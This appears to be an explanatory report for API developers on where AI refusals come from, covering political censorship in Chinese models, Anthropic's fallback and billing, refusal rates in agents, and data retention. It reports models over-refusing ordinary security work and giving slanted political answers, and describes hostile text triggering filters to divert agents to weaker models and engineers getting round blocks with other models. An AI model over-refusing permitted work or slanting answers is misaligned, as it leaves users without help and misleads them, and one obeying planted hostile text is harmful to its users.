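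The results for location are more useful for diagnosis because the model's weights don't change with the user's network address. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements about 74% more often when the request came from India than from Brazil, and 45% more often than when it came from Germany. These are relative differences, so a rate of 10% in Brazil would mean about 17% in India. If the differences aren't due to chance, the service must have treated the requests differently, perhaps through a local filter setting or by adding the location to the prompt.

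Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Soft moderation appeared in 14.3% of German cases and 24.9% of Zulu ones. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that incomplete training data or intentional bias may explain the difference. A model that writes poor Zulu, however, might give a vague answer even when nothing restricts the subject. The researchers also found that moderated replies were about half as long as others and arrived sooner, which they took as a sign of early filtering. But refusals written by the model itself are also short, and short replies take less time to write.

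These rates come from the same classifier whose results contradicted the headline about Gemini in the study of apps and APIs. It was 98.7% accurate on its own test data, but its results matched the human judges' verdicts on only about 60% of answers in that study. It may still be good enough to compare languages or places if it makes similar mistakes in each, but a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference.

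A published refusal score may also not show which layers it covers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. One of its five test sets applies common techniques for getting past refusals. The company tests closed models through their providers' own APIs, so their scores reflect any filters the providers apply. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so their scores reflect the weights alone. An open-weight model that scores lower than a closed one may therefore be equally well tuned, and a business that hosts it behind a filter could get a better result.

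Artificial Analysis treats refusals by the API separately from refusals by the model. A combined rate wouldn't distinguish between two closed models that each refuse 95% of harmful requests, one almost entirely through its own responses and the other through a filter. If the providers removed their filters for an approved customer, the first model would behave much as before, but the second might answer most of those requests.

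### Political questions and Chinese models

The Safety Index leaves out ideological subjects because the right response to them is a matter of judgement, but China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values". The rules apply to several layers. Companies must ensure that their training data is lawful, and prevent banned content by screening it and retraining their models. They must also pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 registered services by November 2025.

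China's internet regulator said that, to comply with a 2025 campaign, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the models that recognise and block politically sensitive and pornographic text. The first change affects training data and the second affects filters, but a user might notice only that a subject had become harder to ask about.

Pan and Xu tested several possible causes in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

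Chinese-language data could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, because the Chinese models' refusal rates differed much less between English and Chinese than they did from those of the American models. Pan and Xu also compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions, on which a generally timid or weak model should still do badly, and found the Chinese and American models much closer together. These results best fit restrictions aimed at particular subjects, though either tuning or filters could apply them.

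The date of the rules is weaker evidence. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins could explain the difference equally well. Pan and Xu call their study observational, and it doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Their measurements came from APIs, so they missed some of what the apps do. In their manual tests, Ernie Bot's app responded to certain prompts by suggesting a new topic and then erased the earlier conversation. The restrictions can also block innocent questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

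DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case, because researchers have tested it through the API and on their own machines, and have described its app. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used the API to ask R1 in Chinese about 646 topics from articles that China had censored, and about 20 unrelated to China. The API blocked four of the sensitive prompts with error 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk", and returned an empty reply to eight more. For another 72 sensitive prompts, about 11%, the model's written reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. None of this happened with the unrelated topics.

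Only the four errors clearly came from a filter. In the 72 cases, R1 could at least write about the topic, so a complete gap in its training data is unlikely. Tuning may have taught the model to drop the subject when it moved from reasoning to answering. But Qiu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed whether any other step comes between the reasoning and the answer. Their measure is also crude, since it would count an answer that discusses a topic in different words as avoiding it.

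The restriction remains when DeepSeek's R1 is run from its downloaded weights, without DeepSeek's servers. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 explicitly refused 2.7% of them and gave the rest a stock answer favourable to China, skipping its usual reasoning in both cases. For instance, when asked for the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, it gave no history and stated that Taiwan has always been part of China.

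DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek tuned from the same base model as R1, responded in either of these ways to only about 13% of the same prompts. The two models share their pretraining data, which suggests that later training caused the gap. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, which fixed R1's rate at 100%.

R1's app also has filters that, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, monitor both prompts and answers and can interrupt or overwrite an answer on a sensitive subject. The paper also describes edited and retrained versions of the open weights that answer political questions and keep most of R1's other abilities. Changing the weights would have little effect on refusals if the app's filters were the only restriction.

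Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek's soft moderation rate was 15.2% higher, in relative terms, when they ran the model locally than when they used the API. If filters added restrictions to those in the weights, one would expect the API to be stricter. But the figure covers only soft moderation, and a question that the API blocked outright would count as hard moderation.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to reproduce the tuned version's activations on ordinary prompts. They then measured how much the two still differed on each of 518 groups of ten prompts. The difference was largest for the group on politically sensitive Chinese subjects. In the same test on a base and a tuned version of Llama 2, the difference for that group was below the average for harmless prompts.

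This suggests that Qwen's sensitivity to these subjects arose after pretraining. Haselhorst and colleagues don't call it deliberate, because the comparison can't distinguish an intended restriction from other effects of tuning. The method also compares activations rather than text, so a large difference doesn't show what the model would write.

Alibaba's hosted models seem to have filters as well. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 Max with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and received error 400 for some of them. These errors suggest a filter on the server, but when the hosted model did answer, the test couldn't separate the effect of its weights from that of the rest of the service. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) received so many errors from several Qwen APIs that their results were unusable. Qwen3-8B still censored 74% of the prompts in the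 paper's full test set when run from downloaded weights, which bypasses those servers.

*Detection Is Cheap* also found that newer open-weight models rarely refuse. Qwen3.5-4B refused none of 16 sensitive questions about China, but its answers scored 5 for pro-government framing on a scale where 1 is neutral. A test that counted only refusals would have found no restrictions on these subjects.

Models from companies outside China also leave things out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures and found some refusals or omissions in every model, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. A model typically either refused or omitted information, and rarely did both.

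To detect a slanted answer, a developer needs to compare it with the answer to a parallel question. *Detection Is Cheap* paired the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with those at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970, where National Guard troops shot student protesters. One model repeated the Chinese government's account of the first and gave a neutral history of the second. The model could evidently write neutrally about a state killing protesters, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the difference. The slant could still come from the training data or from tuning, and a developer would need the base model to tell them apart.

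## What developers using an API need to do

A developer controls some restrictions and has to plan around the rest. The pharmacy chain needs to put each of its requirements somewhere it can be enforced, and its software has to handle requests that the provider blocks.

### Choosing where each requirement goes

| The pharmacy's requirement | Where it belongs | What goes wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
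| Be brief and friendly, and keep to pharmacy matters | System prompt | Fine-tuning for tone can change how often the model refuses medical questions |
| Name this winter's flu strains | Retrieval | A prompt demanding accuracy adds no facts, so the model may name last winter's strains |
| Never refund more than $50 | The pharmacy's own code | A persistent customer may talk the model out of a limit that exists only in the prompt |
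| Keep abusive messages off the site | A filter that the pharmacy runs or configures | The provider's filters may target other harms, such as malware, and let the abuse through |
| Let security staff test exploits | Trusted access | A prompt that calls the staff authorised proves nothing and leaves the provider's filters in place |

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* divides the work in a similar way. It recommends prompts for topic and tone, and a separate filter for unsafe content, which can be OpenAI's free Moderation API or the developer's own. OpenAI also suggests letting the model write less where possible. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, the model could pick the best-matching leaflet, and the pharmacy's program could display the leaflet's text word for word. The model might pick the wrong leaflet, but it couldn't invent a dose. Questions that no leaflet covers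 would go unanswered, so the pharmacy might pass those to a pharmacist.

Developers can also wrongly assume that the API has the safeguards of the provider's chat app. Proof News, a news outlet, saw the difference in about 2024 when it asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. The chat app firmly rejected the idea, but through the API the model answered that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". Anthropic and Meta had also told the outlet that the election safeguards in their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. Those models are now outdated, but the apps still have protections that the API lacks, such as the Claude app's system prompt. A developer who wants the same behaviour has to write the instructions and test them through the API.

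### Handling a block on Anthropic's API

Suppose the pharmacy uses Claude Fable 5.2, and a customer's question about how manufacturers grow a live vaccine triggers the biology filter. The API returns status 200 for the block, not an error. If the filter acted before the model wrote anything, a program that doesn't check `stop_reason` before displaying the response will show the customer a blank reply.

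If the filter acted partway through, the program should discard what it has received, because "Adults can take two tablets" may be the first half of a sentence that ends with an exception for pregnancy. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a program can't parse a tool call (an instruction to a software tool) that breaks off in the middle. The program can keep partial text only if it has set up fallback on a streaming request, since the next model then continues from that text.

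Claude's apps switch to another model automatically after most blocks, but API customers have to turn fallback on, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The simplest way, which is still in beta, is to set the request's `fallbacks` field to `"default"`, which lets Anthropic choose a model based on the category of the block. This setting currently sends biology and AI-development requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The developer can instead list up to three models. The default doesn't have to be updated when Anthropic's recommendations change, while a list ensures that customers get answers only from models the developer has tested.

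Fallback doesn't work for every refused request. Anthropic recommends no other model for requests that ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, so the developer has to change the prompt. A server error or a rate limit on the first model doesn't trigger fallback. If the second model is overloaded or has reached its own rate limit, the program gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. A pharmacy that expects many blocks during flu season therefore needs enough capacity on both models. Server-side fallback doesn't work for batches, which are large sets of requests that the API processes together. Anthropic marks refused requests in a batch as "succeeded", so the developer has to check the results for refusals and resubmit those requests.

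No setting turns fallback on for a whole account, so each request has to include it. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and leave it out. The main chat window could then handle blocks correctly while the "try again" button returned a refusal every time.

The response names the model that answered, but a program can record the wrong one when a block comes partway through a stream, because the stream's opening message has already named the model the developer asked for. The `usage.iterations` field lists every attempt and is the reliable record. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model separately, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. If the pharmacy logs 100 refusals in a day and only 70 fallback answers, up to 30 customers probably got no answer.

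### What a blocked request costs

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it didn't charge for requests that its filters blocked before any output. By September it was charging for these blocks in three categories: `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and because it measures few false positives in these categories. In the other categories, blocks before any output are still free. If the filter acts after the model has started writing, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already sent, whatever the category.

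Developers pay extra for a fallback answer, at the second model's rates. The pharmacy could therefore pay twice for its live vaccine question, once for the request blocked under the `bio` category and once for the answer from Opus 5. Even if false positives are rare across all customers, they may be more common for a business whose harmless questions are mostly about medicine.

Caching could also make switching models expensive. In a long conversation, the service stores its processing of the earlier text to avoid repeating the work for each new message, but a second model can't use the first one's cache. Under the prices in Bricken and colleagues' guide, writing a new cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading an existing one costs a tenth of it. Switching models in a 50,000-token conversation would therefore cost at least as much as 62,500 normal input tokens, compared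 with 5,000 for reading the existing cache.

Anthropic refunds this difference with a fallback credit. Server-side fallback and the retry tool in Anthropic's software libraries apply the credit automatically, but developers who write their own retry code have to claim it. Anthropic gives no credit for blocks on Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model.

### Why refusals matter more to agents

An agent is a program in which a model works through a task over many calls, such as reading files, running searches and checking its own results. If each call has the same independent probability p of a false refusal, the chance of at least one in n calls is

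P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A refusal rate that seems negligible in a chat can interrupt a large share of long tasks. If a model refuses 1% of calls (p = 1%) and refusals are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in 50 calls (n = 50) is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Over 200 calls, it is about 87%. To keep the chance below 5% over 50 calls, the refusal rate must be about 0.1% per call.

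Refusals cluster because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each call, including any text that triggered a filter earlier. Anthropic's checks also cover everything else the model reads, including files, memory and web search results. If the pharmacy's agent opens a folder of toxicology reports, those reports may trigger the same filter on every later step.

A provider can also apply safety checks based on an account's recent requests. OpenAI says that after its systems flag many of an account's requests as risky for cybersecurity or biology, it may temporarily run extra checks on every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These checks slow responses and can stop them. New flags can extend the period.

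When refusals cluster in certain tasks, fewer tasks include a refusal, but those that do are much harder to finish. Suppose 2% of tasks have half their calls refused and the others have none refused. The average refusal rate is still 1% per call, but only about 2% of 50-call tasks include a refusal, and each of those includes about 25. More generally, if the refusal rate P varies between tasks around an average of 1%, the chance that a 50-call task includes a refusal is 1 − E[(1 − P)⁵⁰]. This can't exceed the 40% from the independent case, because (1 − P)⁵⁰ is a convex function of P, so its average is at least 0.99⁵⁰.

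Whether refusals are independent or clustered matters most for retries. If refusals were independent, a single retry would reduce failures from one call in 100 to one in 10,000. In the clustered example, a retry during an affected task fails half the time. Anthropic advises developers not to resend a refused request to the same model, which will usually refuse again, and to stay on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation. A developer should count refusals per task as well as per call, because a 1% refusal rate per call could mean that 40% of tasks are interrupted, or 2%.

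Some agents pass parts of their work to subagents, which make their own API calls. These calls don't inherit the main agent's fallback setting, so the developer has to add it to each one. When a filter blocks one agent's call, only that agent switches to the fallback model. A finished report may then combine work from two models of different ability, so a developer who sees a weak section should check which model wrote it.

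### Testing a product that can switch models

With fallback on, a test score can mix the answers of two models. Professional evaluators had this problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. They could count refusals as failures, let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions, or score only the questions that Fable 5 answered itself.

Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 both with fallback to Opus 4.8 for blocked questions and with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. If the two scores differ only in how they treat blocked questions, Opus 4.8 must have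 correctly answered blocked questions that made up about 38% of the set. The choice of scoring method therefore matters to a company that answers science questions, though a law firm could safely ignore it.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. On tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the safeguards passed work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% is weak evidence of how much the switch lowered the pass rate, because the filters target particular subjects and the diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with.

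Other evaluators made different choices. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which occurred on about 8% of the tasks in its index, so the same model could have several defensible scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

A developer should test with questions from its own product, record which model answered each one, and calculate the results both with and without fallback. Claude Code falls back automatically, so a trial there can look better than the same trial through an API without fallback.

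Fallback could also create a security problem. hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, worries that hostile text in a document or web page could trigger a cybersecurity filter and so switch the task to a weaker model, which might be easier to manipulate. This is plausible because Anthropic's filters also scan material that the user didn't type. But hadad doesn't cite a measured attack, and the danger depends on whether the second model is worse at ignoring hostile instructions.

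Turning fallback off removes this risk, but hostile text could then stop the task. The better choice depends on what the model can do. If the pharmacy's assistant only answers questions, a weaker answer is usually better than none. If an agent can place orders or delete records, stopping and alerting staff is safer. Developers set fallback separately for each request, so the pharmacy can use it for the assistant and leave it out for the agent.

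### Repeating tests after updates

Developers need to keep testing a product even if it is pinned to one version of a model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights behind an existing model name, but the promise doesn't cover its safety classifiers, the router that directs requests, or the code that picks each token. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor, but they have been large for some customers. In August 2026, for example, a new biology classifier sharply reduced fallbacks on Fable 5, and the model name stayed the same.

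Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI regularly changes the model behind `chat-latest`, most recently on November 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The company suggests this name for trying out improvements and recommends the GPT-6.2 family for finished products.

The pharmacy should therefore run its tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the documents, and on a regular schedule to catch unannounced filter changes. The test set needs to be fairly large. If a model refuses none of 300 harmless questions, the pharmacy can be about 95% confident that the refusal rate for such questions is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. This assumes that the test questions vary as much as customers' questions do, because 300 versions of the flu question would reveal little about how the model handles questions on head lice.

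A model can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. Switching to another Claude model may not help if the whole provider is unavailable, so a business that can't tolerate an interruption should keep a tested alternative from a second company. It may need a separate version of its system prompt for each model, since an instruction that lifts a default restriction on one may not do so on the other.

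### Confining a suspension to one user

When many people use a product through one API account, the provider may see their requests as coming from a single customer. If one person repeatedly asks a pharmacy's AI assistant for help with malware, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to its specialised cybersecurity models.

To reduce this risk, the developer can send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, with every request. OpenAI can then suspend only that user, after warnings and a review by its staff. It recommends identifiers for any product where users interact with a model, but doesn't require them. The code should not reveal who the user is, so OpenAI advises hashing an email address or user name (using a function to turn it into a fixed string of characters). For users who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID, though this identifies a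 visit rather than a person.

The identifiers also allow milder measures. OpenAI may delay a user's streamed answer while it runs extra checks, so the answer starts late or doesn't appear. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks the identifier completely. OpenAI states that it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block could shut out a legitimate customer permanently.

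Developers remain responsible even when they send identifiers. OpenAI expects them to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. Identifiers also don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's text, image and voice services, so a developer that uses all three has to send the same identifier to each.

### Stored requests

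Some companies choose a provider partly because it won't store their data. Approved business customers can use zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after it has responded. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are an exception. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the 30-day storage rule applies to them on every platform that offers them.

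If an organisation with zero retention sends a request to Fable 5, the API returns error 400, which can look like a technical fault, and a message that the organisation must enable data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes how to enable it for a single workspace, a separate area within a company's account. The pharmacy could use Fable 5.2 in a workspace for public product information, and an Opus model with zero retention in the workspace that handles prescriptions.

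By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access leaves a record they can't alter. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days but may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention.

Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design its alternative, which stores data in the customer's own cloud, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems look for misuse, and any warning goes to the customer's staff without requiring review by Anthropic staff. Companies waiting for this option have to check whether they qualify for zero retention in the meantime.

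OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days on most of its API services, though approved customers can opt out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system for spotting risks across several interactions while keeping zero retention. Unless a developer arranges otherwise, OpenAI routinely stores the developer's data, whereas Anthropic does so mainly when the developer uses a Mythos-class model or a feature that needs storage.

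Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for health data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but the arrangement generally excludes features in beta. Server-side fallback is in beta, so a US pharmacy that handles patients' records should either confirm that the arrangement covers fallback before sending patient information or write its own retry code.

### Who answers for the output

Providers' terms place much of the responsibility on developers. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by Proof News, make it the developer's "responsibility to evaluate" whether outputs are appropriate and when a person should review them. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

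Reporters at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for small businesses, built with Microsoft, gave inaccurate advice, some of which would have led businesses to break the law. In response, the city added a more prominent warning not to use the chatbot for legal or professional advice, but left it running. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher then at Princeton, told Proof News that providers should at least state which safeguards they apply and which they leave to developers. Without that information, developers don't know which gaps they are responsible for.

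The European Union's AI Act divides duties according to who places a model or a system on the market, and a company that modifies someone else's model can take on some of the original maker's duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold for this at roughly one third of the computing power used to train the original model. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, that would be about 700,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pharmacy replies uses far less, and writing a system prompt or adding documents involves no training. Even above the threshold, the new duties cover only the modification.

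A developer who stays below the threshold is still subject to the rest of the Act. A company that offers a chatbot under its own name generally has to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. If it adapts a general-purpose system for a use that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, it can, even without changing the model's weights, take on the much heavier duties of a high-risk system's maker.

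A provider's terms can settle whether the provider or the developer bears a cost, but they can't take away an injured person's claim under the EU's revised product liability directive. The directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product and doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

### Developers blocked from securing their own software

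Developers also have to keep their products secure, and some complain that providers' safeguards prevent this. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model on European servers, and used it to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair.

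The engineer objected to having to show a passport, wait days for approval and give up exemptions from data retention to protect a service the engineer already controlled. According to the post, criminals just use open models with the refusals removed. Security specialists had been raising similar objections since June. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who found that Fable rejected even requests to read blog posts that touched on cybersecurity. Luta Security complained that the safeguards make defenders move more slowly than attackers.

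These complaints rest on the technical argument that defending software and attacking it involve the same steps. Willison (2026) quotes an argument in favour of asking a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why a fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. Testing a security fix often requires attempting the attack it is meant to stop, so a filter that blocks the attempt also blocks the test.

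According to Anthropic, ordinary development needs no special permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that its generally available models can review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts, but that people may need approval for work such as validating exploits. The lowest of the programme's three tiers, Defense Access, is open to individuals and has a two-day target for decisions. The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so an approved team's requests to Fable 5.2 will still go through the ordinary filters. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate defensive work, and offers Daybreak for approved customers.

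This answers some of the complaint. The engineer also wanted to find out whether published exploits would work against the company's services, which is work Anthropic wants to verify first. The programme's current rules also let organisations with an existing retention exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it for internal work. But a one-line fix is the kind of everyday development that Anthropic promises will work without approval, and here it apparently didn't. The post doesn't show the blocked request, so an outsider can't tell whether the fix or something else in the session triggered the filter.

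Approval covers only a company's internal work. Anthropic requires a separate application before a company uses this access to serve its own customers, and it doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. A firm that wants to sell a security chatbot therefore has to build it within the standard safeguards or use another model. An in-house team can apply, but should do so before it needs the access, because a two-day wait matters a great deal when attackers are already using a newly published flaw.
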